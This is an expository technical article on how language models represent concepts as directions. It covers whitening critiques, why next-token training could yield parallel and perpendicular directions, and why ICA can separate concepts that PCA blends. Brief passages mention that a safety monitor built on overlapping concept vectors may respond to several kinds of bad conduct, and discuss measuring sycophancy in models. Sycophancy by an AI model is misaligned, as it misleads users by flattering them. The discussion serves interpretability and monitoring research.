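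This requirement means that the token vectors of all animal words must have the same inner product with the animal vector. Otherwise, a word with a larger inner product would become more likely relative to the other animal words. With a suitable origin, all other words have an inner product of zero with the animal vector. The animal vector then has a natural length, at which its inner product with each animal word's token vector equals its squared length.

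For example, if every mammal word is at (1, 1), every bird word at (1, −1) and all other words at the origin, then the animal vector is (1, 0), the mammal vector (1, 1) and the bird vector (1, −1). The mammal and animal vectors are 45 degrees apart, as related concepts should be less than 90 degrees apart. But the steps from animal to mammal, (0, 1), and from mammal to bird, (0, −2), are both perpendicular to the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove that both kinds of step are perpendicular to the broader category's vector whenever exact vectors for the categories exist. They represent a set of alternatives as a polytope, a solid with one alternative at each corner, so mammal, bird, reptile and fish form a tetrahedron.

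To test this on Gemma-2B, Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each category had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. After whitening the token vectors, they estimated each category's vector from some of its words and measured how far the held-out words extended along it. They predicted 1 for members and 0 for other words. Held-out members averaged close to 1 for most noun categories, and random words averaged close to 0. When the token vectors were shuffled among the words, the held-out members no longer stood out. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025), presenting the same work at a conference, also reported that the cosines between category vectors reflect how closely the categories are related in WordNet.

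### Made-up categories pass some of the same tests

Critics ran the published code on lists of unrelated words and got the same perpendicular directions and polytopes. They also got them with real animal categories after replacing the model's token vectors with random ones. They concluded that whitening and high dimension are enough to produce this geometry, so finding it is no evidence of what a model has learned.

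Their argument starts with a simplified model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening then makes all the token vectors perpendicular and equally long (exactly so if we don't subtract the mean first, and very nearly so otherwise). Set their length to one. For any set T of |T| tokens, the average of their vectors has an inner product of 1/|T| with each member, and its squared length is also 1/|T|. By Park and colleagues' definition, this average is the vector for T. For any smaller set S inside T,

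mean(S)·mean(T) = 1/|T| = mean(T)·mean(T),

so mean(T) is perpendicular to mean(S) − mean(T). The sets could be {kettle, otter, trumpet} and {otter}. The "parent" and "child" satisfy the theorem perfectly, although the parent category is meaningless.

Real models have far more tokens than dimensions (about 256,000 versus 2,048 in Gemma-2B), so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. The critics argue that the result should still hold approximately, because random vectors in 2,048 dimensions have cosines of only about 0.02.

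Whitening moves real token vectors towards this baseline. After whitening, tokens have a variance of one along every direction, so the difference between two random tokens has a variance of two along every direction. In d dimensions, the squared length of that difference averages 2d. Its squared component along any fixed direction averages 2, which is 1/d of the average squared length, just as for random vectors. Near-zero inner products are therefore the default after whitening, although particular directions can still overlap.

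The polytopes are even easier to explain, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and in thousands of dimensions another random vector will almost never fall inside it.

The critics also objected that the vectors for joy and sadness came out perpendicular, when opposites should point in opposite directions. Kiho Park, the first author of both papers, replied that the critics' plot had not included an estimate of the vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, he found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, about ten standard deviations above the mean for random directions. The vectors are therefore neither perpendicular nor opposite. The theory doesn't require them to be opposite, because "is about joy" and "is about sadness" are separate features, and the contrast between them is the difference of their vectors.

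Park agreed that the original experiments lacked good baselines, and the revised paper added several. One replaced each category's parent with a random one. The step from parent to child was then no longer perpendicular to the parent, which he took as evidence that high dimension alone doesn't explain the result. He is right about this relation, but random vectors would fail the test too, because the relation requires the child's vector to contain the parent's. If an unrelated parent and child are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the step to the child is −0.71.

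A second baseline shuffled the token vectors among the words but kept the smaller sets inside the larger ones. The vectors were still perpendicular, which confirms the critics' point about nested sets. Park then estimated parent and child from separate words, with no tokens in common. The real categories still passed the test, but the shuffled ones now failed. In the simplified model, the means of two sets with no shared tokens have an inner product of zero, so mean(S) no longer contains mean(T). In real categories, words the analyst never used for the child still help to locate its parent, which is evidence of learned structure.

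Given this criticism, the near-zero entries in the LLaMA-2 heat map and the polytopes are weak evidence. So is the finding that the step from mammal to bird is perpendicular to animal, since random vectors would give the same result. The definition of a causal inner product doesn't answer the criticism, because it requires zeros between separable concepts but doesn't require related concepts to overlap. However, whitening cannot explain why held-out word pairs align, or why held-out animal words extend the right distance along the animal vector.

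After whitening, a near-zero cosine can't be interpreted without comparing it with results for shuffled or made-up concepts. This is not a reason to go back to raw cosines, which also depend on the scale of the model's axes, as *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) points out.

### Newer evidence and exceptions

Recent work on hierarchies relies less on exact right angles. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) examined branches of WordNet using principal components, the perpendicular axes along which data vary most. In both word2vec, an older set of word vectors, and large language models, the leading components separated broad branches and later ones finer divisions. The paper concludes that hierarchical geometry is real and robust, but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept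 directions.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, drops the requirement that directions be perpendicular. Each attribute, such as "can fly" or "can hunt", has a direction and a threshold, and a concept is the region where all its attributes exceed their thresholds. Birds of prey lie where the regions for "bird" and "predator" overlap. A concept can therefore have two parents, whatever the angle between the attribute directions. Xiong reports evidence for this structure in WordNet categories of animals, plants, food, events and cognition.

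Token vectors aren't enough to determine what happens inside a model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for studying hierarchies in the middle layers. The method also handles names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" as an example of a baseball player.

Concept directions may also lie in different parts of the two spaces. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) compared concept directions in the activations of 17 models with matched random directions. In every model, the concept directions tended to lie away from the dominant dimensions of the space. The paper also tested differences between token vectors in four models, and these were concentrated in the dominant dimensions. Angles between token vectors are therefore a poor guide to angles between activations.

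Some concept vectors in newer models are clearly not perpendicular, such as the safety-related vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues computed in Qwen3-8B. A monitor for one kind of bad conduct will therefore probably respond to others. These angles don't contradict a claim about separable concepts, since many of those safety concepts are related to each other.

Thing⇒part seems to have failed in LLaMA-2 because the label "part of" covers several concepts, each with its own direction. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) tested a general part–whole direction on more pairs, and only 10% to 14% of them aligned with it better than the best-aligned random pair. The paper then computed a separate direction for each class of part and whole, and these directions were very different.

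## Why next-token training could produce this geometry

The softmax formula doesn't require difference vectors for the same concept to be parallel. A model with enough dimensions could place "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" at four unrelated points and still predict well. Yet held-out word pairs align far better than expected by chance. Jiang and colleagues, who measured cosines in LLaMA-2, proposed that this alignment results from next-token statistics and the way gradient descent adjusts vectors to fit them.

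### A simplified model of language

The model reduces language to m binary concepts. Each token stands for one full setting of these concepts, so every concept has exact counterfactual pairs. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next token is "king" or "queen". Their probabilities depend only on the concepts the context fixes.

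With three binary concepts there are 8 tokens. There are 27 kinds of context, because a context can set each concept to 0, set it to 1 or leave it open. The concepts may depend on one another, and a dependency graph links those that depend on each other directly. Once we know the values of a concept's neighbours in the graph, the remaining concepts add no information about it.

The language model in this simplified world is a table with one vector for each context and one for each token, combined by the softmax formula. It has no layers or attention, so if concept directions appear here, producing them does not require a transformer's architecture.

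### Equal odds give parallel differences

Suppose gender is independent of every other concept and 40% of the words are female. The log ratio of female to male is then ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, for royalty and commoners alike. If the model has learned this ratio, every context d that leaves gender open satisfies

λ(d)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = −0.41 = λ(d)·(γ(woman) − γ(man)).

Subtracting one side from the other shows that the gap between the two difference vectors is orthogonal to every such λ(d). The two difference vectors are therefore identical within the subspace that these context vectors span. Jiang and colleagues state a weaker form of the theorem, in which the difference vectors are parallel.

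The theorem doesn't cover the rest of the space. It leaves out contexts that fix gender, because one word of each pair has probability zero there and the log ratio is infinite. Yet gender matters most in these contexts. If a concept's two values are equally likely, the log ratio is zero, so the shared vector is zero and has no direction.

The theorem also assumes more than accurate prediction. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", both "man" and "woman" should have probability zero, so the data do not determine the ratio of their probabilities. The theorem still requires the model to give them the usual ratio.

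If gender depends on other concepts, the ratio differs from pair to pair. Jiang and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case. The difference vectors of a concept with k neighbours in the graph lie in a subspace of at most 2^k dimensions, again after projecting out the contexts with zero probabilities. This limit is one dimension for an independent concept and eight for a concept with three neighbours.

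Equal ratios are an old explanation for word analogies. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) works it out for older word vectors, which come from counts of how often words occur near each other. It too treats a word as a setting of binary attributes, and it assumes that each attribute affects these counts independently. The attributes' effects then multiply, so their logarithms add, and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals "queen" exactly. Twelve attributes give 4,096 possible words, and the structure persisted under added noise even when only 15% of those words were kept. The model also explains an earlier finding that an analogy can persist after every word pair that exemplifies it is removed from the text.

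### Probabilities of zero give parallel differences too

In a context that fixes gender as female, "king" should have probability zero. Softmax can't produce an exact zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores of "queen" and "king". A finite gap is enough to match the ratio between two nonzero probabilities. Jiang and colleagues argue that the gaps that keep growing therefore come to dominate the directions of the difference vectors.

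To study this effect alone, they consider only two contexts, which fix gender as female or male and leave everything else open. If their vectors are λ₁ and λ₀, a counterfactual pair with difference vector δ contributes

exp(−λ₁·δ) + exp(λ₀·δ)

to the loss. Minimising this is the same as training a linear classifier, with weights δ, to separate λ₁ from λ₀. By a known result, gradient descent on such a loss converges to the maximum-margin direction, which separates the points by the widest margin for a given length of δ. Every pair has the same two points to separate, so all the difference vectors for gender approach the same direction and their cosines approach 1.

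For example, let λ₁ be (1, 1) and λ₀ be (−1, 1). Many directions separate these points, but (1, 0) has the widest margin. Suppose the difference vector for "king" and "queen" starts at (0, 1) and the one for "man" and "woman" at (0, −2), so they point in opposite directions. With very small training steps, the first coordinate of each vector grows while the second shrinks. When both first coordinates have reached 3, the vectors are about (3, 0.06) and (3, −0.18), less than five degrees apart.

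This argument holds the context vectors fixed, whereas a real model trains them together with the token vectors. In the simplest joint case, there is one context difference u, one token difference v and a loss L = exp(−u·v). A step of gradient descent with learning rate η adds ηLv to u and ηLu to v, so

new (u + v) = (1 + ηL)(u + v),

new (u − v) = (1 − ηL)(u − v).

The sum keeps its direction and grows without limit while the difference shrinks, so both vectors end up pointing along their sum. Jiang and colleagues extend this to all the pairs for one concept, assuming the vectors start perpendicular and equally long. The token differences then align with one another and with λ₁ − λ₀, so the concept's reading and writing directions coincide. Jiang and colleagues call such a concept's representations matched.

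This result may help explain why ordinary cosines were fairly informative in LLaMA-2. The same output probabilities are possible in stretched coordinates, where reading and writing directions differ. In this simplified problem, however, gradient descent from a balanced initialization does not lead to such coordinates.

### Why different concepts become perpendicular

The orthogonality theorem concerns two different concepts, i and j, that are separated in the dependency graph. Take a token's concept setting c and a context d that agrees with it but leaves i open. If every concept setting has a positive probability and the model predicts the relevant probabilities exactly, then

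γ(c with i = 1) − γ(c with i = 0) is perpendicular to λ(d with j fixed as in c) − λ(d with j open).

The corollary is that if both concepts also have matched representations, their token differences are perpendicular to each other.

When the context leaves both gender and royalty open, the next-token probabilities might be 30% for "king", 10% for "queen", 35% for "man" and 25% for "woman". A context that makes clear the person is royal rules out "man" and "woman", which raises "king" to 75% and "queen" to 25%. The ratio of "king" to "queen" is still three to one, so the change in the context vector has an inner product of zero with γ(queen) − γ(king). The same holds for "man" and "woman" in a context that rules out royalty. If the two gender differences are parallel, gender is perpendicular to the change from commoner to royal.

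Gender and royalty are not independent in this example, since female words make up 25% of the probability on royal words but 42% of the probability on other words. The argument still works because a context that allows both words of a pair cannot change the ratio of their probabilities. The concepts therefore don't need to be separated in the graph. Given parallel differences and matched representations, dependent concepts must also have perpendicular directions, so perpendicular directions are not evidence that two concepts are statistically independent.

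Experiments with real transformers support this. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. Each combination of their outputs had its own token, 432 in all, and nothing in the data marked which tokens had an output in common. The trained model's activations used about 10 dimensions, rather than the 242 needed to track every combination jointly, and each process had its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. This also happened when the processes influenced one another, provided they were independent given the observed tokens. When they weren't, separate subspaces made predictions worse, but models still learned them first and added dimensions later.

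Another possible explanation is that models need this geometry to handle new combinations of concepts. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) proves a result of this kind for image models. Under its assumptions, if a model's linear classifiers handle new combinations correctly, the differences between embeddings that come from changing the same concept must be parallel, and those that come from changing different concepts must be perpendicular.

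### What the simulations found

The gradient-descent theorems cover only part of training, so Jiang and colleagues simulated all of it. They generated random dependency graphs, drew each concept's conditional probabilities at random between 0.3 and 0.7, and sampled concept settings. They then hid random entries of each setting and trained the table of vectors to predict the full setting from the remaining entries. In the main experiment, the vectors had as many dimensions as there were concepts.

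| Simulation | Cosine among token differences | Cosine among context differences | Cosine between token and context differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 concepts, all contexts | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 6 concepts, all contexts | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 7 concepts, all contexts | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 7 concepts, all contexts, Adam optimiser | 0.966 | 0.918 | 0.929 |
| 10 concepts, at most 50 patterns of hidden entries | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
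| 10 concepts, some contexts and tokens missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, some contexts and tokens missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

The cosines are averages over pairs that differ in the same concept. They are close to 1 even though the graphs were random and the vectors did not start out exactly perpendicular, so the differences can be parallel without independent concepts or the theorem's special starting point. Using fewer dimensions than concepts reduced the alignment only slightly.

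Differences for separate concepts were nearly perpendicular, even when the concepts depended on each other. High dimension can explain this in LLaMA-2 but not here, because random directions in seven dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.38 in absolute value. However, the published values are averages over ten runs, and if the cosines were averaged with their signs, positive and negative values could partly cancel.

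The context differences are much less aligned in the last two rows, which are the closest to real language. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the larger problems may have needed more training, or that missing tokens add zero probabilities that pull the vectors in other directions.

### Where the model departs from real language

No real vocabulary has a separate token for every combination of concept values. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens can cover all combinations of at most 17 binary concepts, and the 27 concepts studied in LLaMA-2 would need about 134 million tokens. Many tokens also have several meanings. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) drops the assumption that tokens and combinations match one to one, and gives a theorem relating context vectors to the log probabilities of concepts.

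A more serious gap is that the gradient-descent theorem considers only contexts that fix a single concept. In full training, a context that fixes both royalty and gender separates "king" from "queen" but does not require separating "man" from "woman", since both should have probability zero. The two pairs then have different points to separate, so their difference vectors need not converge to the same direction. Jiang and colleagues found this when they trained a three-concept model only on contexts that fixed the first two concepts. The difference vectors for the second concept pointed in different directions depending on whether the first concept was 1 or 0. Parallel differences in the complete simulations thus depend on having enough contexts that leave concepts open.

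A passage of several hundred words almost never appears twice in the training data, so each one comes with a single next token. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out in *Structure Before Collapse* that existing theory makes a prediction for this case. With enough capacity and training, the representations of contexts with different next tokens should end up equally far apart, whatever concepts the contexts share. If "red circle", "blue circle", "red square" and "blue square" were equally far apart, the difference between the two circles would be perpendicular to the difference between the two squares, and colour would have no common direction.

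They trained small transformers on artificial languages in which every context had exactly one possible next token. In the simplest language, each token combined one of two colours with one of four shapes. Early in training, contexts that shared a colour or shape had similar vectors, and in some models this pattern matched the hidden concepts almost perfectly. The pattern later faded, and in the largest models the distances between vectors became more equal. Shared concepts can therefore shape the vectors even when each context has only one possible next token. It is unclear whether large language models ever reach the later stage, since these transformers saw the same few hundred or few thousand examples up to 10,000 times. Real training data also contain many short contexts that recur with different next tokens.

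Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, also find that alignment can peak and then decline. They solved the training of a simple linear network on two binary concepts, such as shape and colour, and derived the final cosine between the two difference vectors for shape:

cosine = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

Here ν_x measures the strength of effects specific to combinations of shape and color, such as something true only of red squares and blue circles, relative to the strength of shape in the inputs. ν_y does the same for the targets. If both are 0.25, the final cosine is 0.6. It reaches 1 only if the inputs or the targets have no such combined effects. When the network starts with very small weights, the cosine can stay near 1 for a long time before falling to its final value, so the differences may look more parallel during training than they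 will at the end.

Their network minimises squared error rather than the softmax loss, so the formula does not apply directly to language models, but it suggests one reason why cosines are so much lower in real models than in the simulations. Architecture also contributes to this gap. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model, Yang and colleagues replaced the nonlinear function in the MLP just before the final activations with one that leaves its input unchanged. This made the difference vectors more parallel for all 18 language-pair concepts they tested.

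How often a relation appears in the training text also matters. Lee and colleagues cite work which found that two language models had linear representations of common relations, such as country and capital, but not of rare ones, such as company and chief executive. The theorems of Jiang and colleagues, like those of Park and colleagues, apply only to the last layer.

Finally, the simplified model takes human concepts as given and describes only how training arranges them. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) starts instead from a table of which tokens can follow which contexts. All the vectors can vary freely and have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. The geometry then follows the table's singular vectors, which are perpendicular axes ordered by how much of the table's variation each one captures. In a simplified version of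 training, the strongest axes are learned first. In a small data set about living things, the first axis separated animals from plants. The second separated mammals from other animals, but it also separated growth from reproduction among the properties of plants. The human concept "mammal" corresponds to a combination of positions on both axes, so the axes that training favours need not each correspond to one human concept.

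## Why principal components mix concepts and independent components can separate them

Suppose training has arranged concepts along directions, and an analyst wants to find them using only a large sample of activations, without a list of word pairs. Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) are two standard ways to choose axes for such a sample. PCA finds the concept directions only under conditions that language models probably don't meet. ICA needs different conditions, and when they hold, enough data will determine the directions.

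An axis that blends two concepts can hide which one a model is using. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof et al., 2023) describes an image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most of the jack-o'-lantern pictures had dark backgrounds, and the classifier had learned to use darkness as a cue. An analyst whose axes mixed darkness with pumpkins would have missed that cue.

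### Activations as mixtures

Both methods start from a linear model. Once we have subtracted the average activation, each activation x is

x = As = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ.

The columns of the matrix A are the concept directions a₁ to aₙ, and s lists how strongly each concept is present. For a passage about French cooking, the strengths of "French" and "food" might be large and most others close to zero. The analyst observes x but not A or s. This version of the model has no noise and exactly as many concepts as dimensions.

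Doubling a direction and halving its strength leaves x unchanged, so the scale of each concept is arbitrary. The usual convention is to scale every strength to have a variance of one. A concept whose contribution to x varies a lot then has a long column in A.

### What the covariance leaves open

PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to it, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, meaning the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. PCA uses no other information about the data. If the strengths are uncorrelated, that matrix is

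Cov(x) = A Cov(s) Aᵀ = AAᵀ.

For any rotation Q, we can replace the strengths s with Qs and the directions A with AQᵀ. Because QᵀQ is the identity, AQᵀQs is still As and AQᵀQAᵀ is still AAᵀ. The new strengths are also uncorrelated with variance one, so we can't use the covariance to distinguish the true concepts from a rotated set in which every "concept" is a blend of the true ones. The rotation has one undetermined angle in two dimensions and about 8.4 million in 4,096 dimensions.

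PCA picks one of these solutions by requiring perpendicular directions. Leemann and colleagues state that PCA recovers every concept, up to order and sign, if the strengths are uncorrelated, the concept directions are exactly perpendicular, and no two concepts have the same variance along their directions. This holds even if the strengths are Gaussian. Concept directions in language models are at best nearly perpendicular, and a small departure from perpendicular can matter a great deal.

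### Two concepts that PCA blends

In a simple example, two independent concepts are each active in 10% of texts. An active concept has a strength of +√10 or −√10 with equal probability, and an inactive one has a strength of zero, so each has a variance of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Their directions have the same length and a cosine of 0.05, which makes them nearly perpendicular, at about 87 degrees.

The principal components are a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂, with variances of 1.05 and 0.95. The sum lies about 44 degrees from each concept, almost as far from both as possible. The difference lies about 46 degrees from a₁ and −a₂. If a₁ and a₂ were exactly perpendicular, the covariance would be the identity matrix, every direction would have the same variance, and sampling noise alone would determine the components.

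Unequal variances help, but only when they differ by much more than the overlap between the directions:

| Variance of the first concept (the second has variance 1) | Angle from first component to first concept | Angle from second component to second concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 44° | 46° |
| 1.05 | 31° | 33° |
| 1.10 | 22° | 25° |
| 1.50 | 6° | 8° |
| 2.00 | 3° | 6° |

The first concept would have a variance of 1.05 if it were active in 10.5% of texts instead of 10%. So the principal components depend on the mix of texts as well as on the model. Suppose one analyst's collection has slightly more of the first concept (10.5% against 10%) and another's has slightly more of the second. Their first principal components will be 26 degrees apart, even though the model and its concept directions are the same.

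A language model has thousands of dimensions, and many of its concepts probably have similar variances, so principal components could blend many of them. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gives a possible example. It took the top ten principal components from data on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say, and listed the tokens that each component favoured. One end of the components favoured analytical words such as "reasoning" and "rationale", and the other favoured words of agreement, such as "indeed" and "truly", together with rare fragments of computer code. A token list is only indirect evidence of mixing, since it doesn't show which concepts varied in the data.

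The blended components do leave a trace in the example, though not in the covariance. Scale the sum and the difference of the two strengths to variance one:

y₊ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and y₋ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

y₊ and y₋ are uncorrelated but not independent. When y₊ is √5, exactly one concept is active, so y₋ must be √5 or −√5, although it is zero in 81.5% of all texts. If the two were independent, the average of y₊²y₋² would be 1, but here it is 4.5. PCA does not use fourth-order averages like this one.

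### What independence adds

ICA assumes that the strengths are independent instead of requiring the directions to be perpendicular. Independence means that knowing one strength gives no information about another, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation.

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce ICA with the example of two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices, and ICA recovers the voices without knowing the weights. In brain recordings from 122 magnetic sensors around a volunteer's head, ICA also separated the signals produced by biting, blinking, the heartbeat and a digital watch a metre away.

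Pierre Comon published the central theorem in 1994, and Leemann and colleagues restate it for concept discovery. It assumes that

- the strengths are independent and none is constant;
- at most one of them has a Gaussian distribution;
- the matrix A is invertible.

Any linear map that turns the activations into independent coordinates must then recover the original strengths, up to the changes in order, sign and scale that identifiability allows. The directions can lie at any angle to one another as long as A is invertible, and the strengths can have equal variances.

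The theorem also implies that the strengths ICA recovers don't depend on the coordinate system. Multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix B changes the mixing matrix from A to BA but leaves the strengths unchanged. Principal components, however, generally change when B stretches some coordinates more than others.

To see why the strengths can't all be Gaussian, suppose two independent Gaussian strengths have variance one. Their joint density is

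p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A scatter plot of them is a round cloud, and rotating the cloud changes nothing. The rotated coordinates are independent too, so no amount of data and no cleverer statistic can reveal which pair of axes was the original one. A single Gaussian strength does no harm, because the other concepts determine the only direction left for it. With two Gaussian strengths among many others, ICA can find the plane they share after whitening but not the two axes within it.

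Many concepts in text are probably far from Gaussian. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that an interpretable direction usually responds strongly to a few kinds of token and barely to the rest, so its values have a peak near zero and heavy tails. The assumption that concepts are independent is harder to defend, because concepts such as darkness and jack-o'-lanterns occur together. A model may also have more concepts than dimensions.

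### Finding the rotation

ICA usually begins by whitening the activations. Whitening turns the mixing matrix into an orthogonal one, whose columns are perpendicular and have length one. If z is the whitened activation and Ã the new mixing matrix, then z = Ãs, and

I = Cov(z) = ÃÃᵀ.

In the example, whitening stretches or shrinks the data along the sum and difference until both have variance one. In those coordinates, the concept directions, originally 87 degrees apart, become (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which are perpendicular to each other and 45 degrees from the principal components. Only a rotation remains to be found. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) explains that the widely used FastICA algorithm takes the output of PCA, scaled to variance one, and multiplies it by an orthogonal matrix, which is the final rotation that distinguishes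 ICA from PCA.

ICA chooses the rotation by looking for coordinates that are as non-Gaussian as possible. The simplest measure is excess kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean zero and variance one is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3.

It is zero for a Gaussian. For each concept in the example, E[s⁴] is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the excess kurtosis is 7. Now measure the whitened data along a direction at angle t from the first concept. The measured value is y = s₁ cos t + s₂ sin t. The kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by a number multiplies its kurtosis by the fourth power of that number. So

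kurt(y) = 7(cos⁴t + sin⁴t).

The kurtosis is 7 when the direction coincides with a concept and falls to its minimum of 3.5 halfway between the two concepts, where the principal components lie. Rotating the direction either way from a principal component raises the kurtosis until the direction reaches a concept.

The central limit theorem implies that a sum of many independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. An equal mixture of n such concepts has an excess kurtosis of 7/n, so a mixture of a hundred has only 0.07 and is hard to tell from Gaussian noise. To undo the mixing, an analyst can search for the directions along which the data look least Gaussian.

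There is also a more rigorous reason. Among all variables with the same variance, a Gaussian one has the highest entropy, which is a measure of unpredictability. Negentropy, written J(y), is the amount by which the entropy of y falls short of that maximum. Hyvärinen and Oja show that if the coordinates y₁ to yₙ are uncorrelated and have variance one, then

mutual information = constant − (J(y₁) + … + J(yₙ)).

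Mutual information is zero only when the coordinates are fully independent. Making the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible in total is therefore the same as making them as independent as possible.

Kurtosis is an imperfect measure of non-Gaussianity. A concept active in a fraction p of texts, with strengths of ±1/√p, has an excess kurtosis of 1/p − 3. That is 97 for a concept active in 1% of texts but zero for one active in a third of them, even though a variable with only three possible values is not Gaussian. Kurtosis is also very sensitive to outliers. Adding one value ten standard deviations from the mean to 999 Gaussian values raises the sample's excess kurtosis from about zero to nearly 8, more than that of a real concept in the example. Language model activations contain such outliers, as Liu and Han point out.

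### How FastICA works

FastICA finds one direction at a time in the whitened data, starting from a random vector w of length one. It repeats two steps:

1. Compute w⁺ = E[z g(w·z)] − E[g′(w·z)] w, where E is the average over the sample.
2. Divide w⁺ by its length to get the new w.

The algorithm stops when the old and new vectors point the same way, apart from a possible change of sign. The function g determines the measure of non-Gaussianity, and g(u) = u³ corresponds to kurtosis. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend functions that grow more slowly, such as g(u) = tanh(u), which limits the influence of outliers because its value stays between −1 and 1.

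In the example, the cubic version has a simple form. If w lies at angle t from the first concept, with coordinates (cos t, sin t) along the two concepts, the first step gives

w⁺ = 7(cos³t, sin³t),

so each round replaces the tangent of the angle with its cube. Starting 40 degrees from the first concept, the angle falls to 31 degrees, then 12, then 0.5, and after a fourth round it is less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. A start at 50 degrees leads to the second concept just as quickly. At exactly 45 degrees the vector doesn't move, but any small disturbance sends it towards one of the concepts.

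To find further components, the algorithm removes from each new vector its projection onto the vectors already found. Otherwise, several searches could end at the same concept. Another version updates all the vectors together and makes them perpendicular after every round, so that no component takes precedence by being found earlier.

The algorithm returns an answer even when the theorem's assumptions are false. If the data are not a mixture of independent variables, it returns the most non-Gaussian directions it can find. Hyvärinen and Oja note that these may still be interesting, but they are not guaranteed to be the sources of the data. A component with high kurtosis therefore doesn't establish that the model encodes an independent concept in that direction.

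### Reading and writing directions in the same space

After ICA has estimated A, each concept has two directions. Its writing direction is the column aᵢ, because adding aᵢ to an activation raises the strength of concept i by one and leaves the other strengths alone. Its reading direction rᵢ is the corresponding row of A⁻¹, because s = A⁻¹x and therefore sᵢ = rᵢ·x. Since A⁻¹A is the identity,

rᵢ·aᵢ = 1, and rᵢ·aⱼ = 0 for every other concept j.

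In Park and colleagues' theory of the last layer, a concept's reading direction is in the space of token vectors and its writing direction is in the space of context vectors. Here both directions are in activation space, but they can still differ.

Suppose the writing directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. The reading directions are then (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Measuring the first concept with its writing direction gives s₁ + 0.6s₂, which wrongly includes part of the second concept's strength. Steering with the first reading direction wrongly lowers the second strength by 0.6 for every unit it adds to the first.

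The covariance converts one kind of direction into the other. With strengths of variance one,

aᵢ = Cov(x) rᵢ.

Multiplying a principal component by the covariance matrix changes only its length, so its reading and writing directions are always parallel. PCA therefore cannot represent concepts like the two above, which each need one vector for measurement and a different one for steering.

Liu and Han's software uses separate maps for reading and writing. The reading map turns an activation into component scores, which they use to find the texts where each component is strong. The writing map is the pseudo-inverse of the reading map, and they use its vectors for steering and for comparison with the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders. The pseudo-inverse replaces an ordinary inverse when there are fewer components than dimensions.

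In the whitened space, ICA components are perpendicular by construction, even if the concepts have a cosine of 0.6 in the original space or the data are pure Gaussian noise. So only the angles between writing directions in the original space can count as a finding about the model.

An analyst should compare the angles between independent components in the original space with the angles between random axes, made by randomly rotating the whitened data and mapping the resulting axes back to that space. Uniformly random directions are the wrong baseline because, if a few dimensions hold most of the variance, mapping back tilts all the axes towards those dimensions, and even meaningless components will have large cosines with one another.

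### When PCA works on contrasting pairs

People who want to steer a model often apply PCA to contrasting pairs of texts, and this can succeed where PCA on ordinary activations fails. If the two texts differ only in concept i, every other term in the mixture cancels:

x⁺ − x⁻ = (sᵢ⁺ − sᵢ⁻)aᵢ.

The difference within a pair is a multiple of the concept's writing direction, whatever that direction's angle to those of other concepts. The pairs supply information that the covariance lacks, and the choice of pairs determines which concept the analysis will find. Scherbakov and colleagues note that the same concept can yield different directions when contrasted with different opposites. They had their story generators write one shared setup for each pair of stories, so that the two would differ in little besides the concept.

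Real pairs always differ in other ways too, and the result then depends on whether the mean difference is subtracted first, as it is in standard PCA. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider the ideal case in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The mean difference is then that vector, so subtracting it leaves only zeros and the first principal component is undefined.

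There are two common remedies. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random, so that the differences average out to zero. *EasySteer* (2025), a software package for steering, offers a version that measures both texts from the midpoint of their pair. Each pair then contributes half its difference with a plus sign and half with a minus sign, which has the same effect. If μ is the mean difference and C the covariance of the differences, PCA now works on

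μμᵀ + C.

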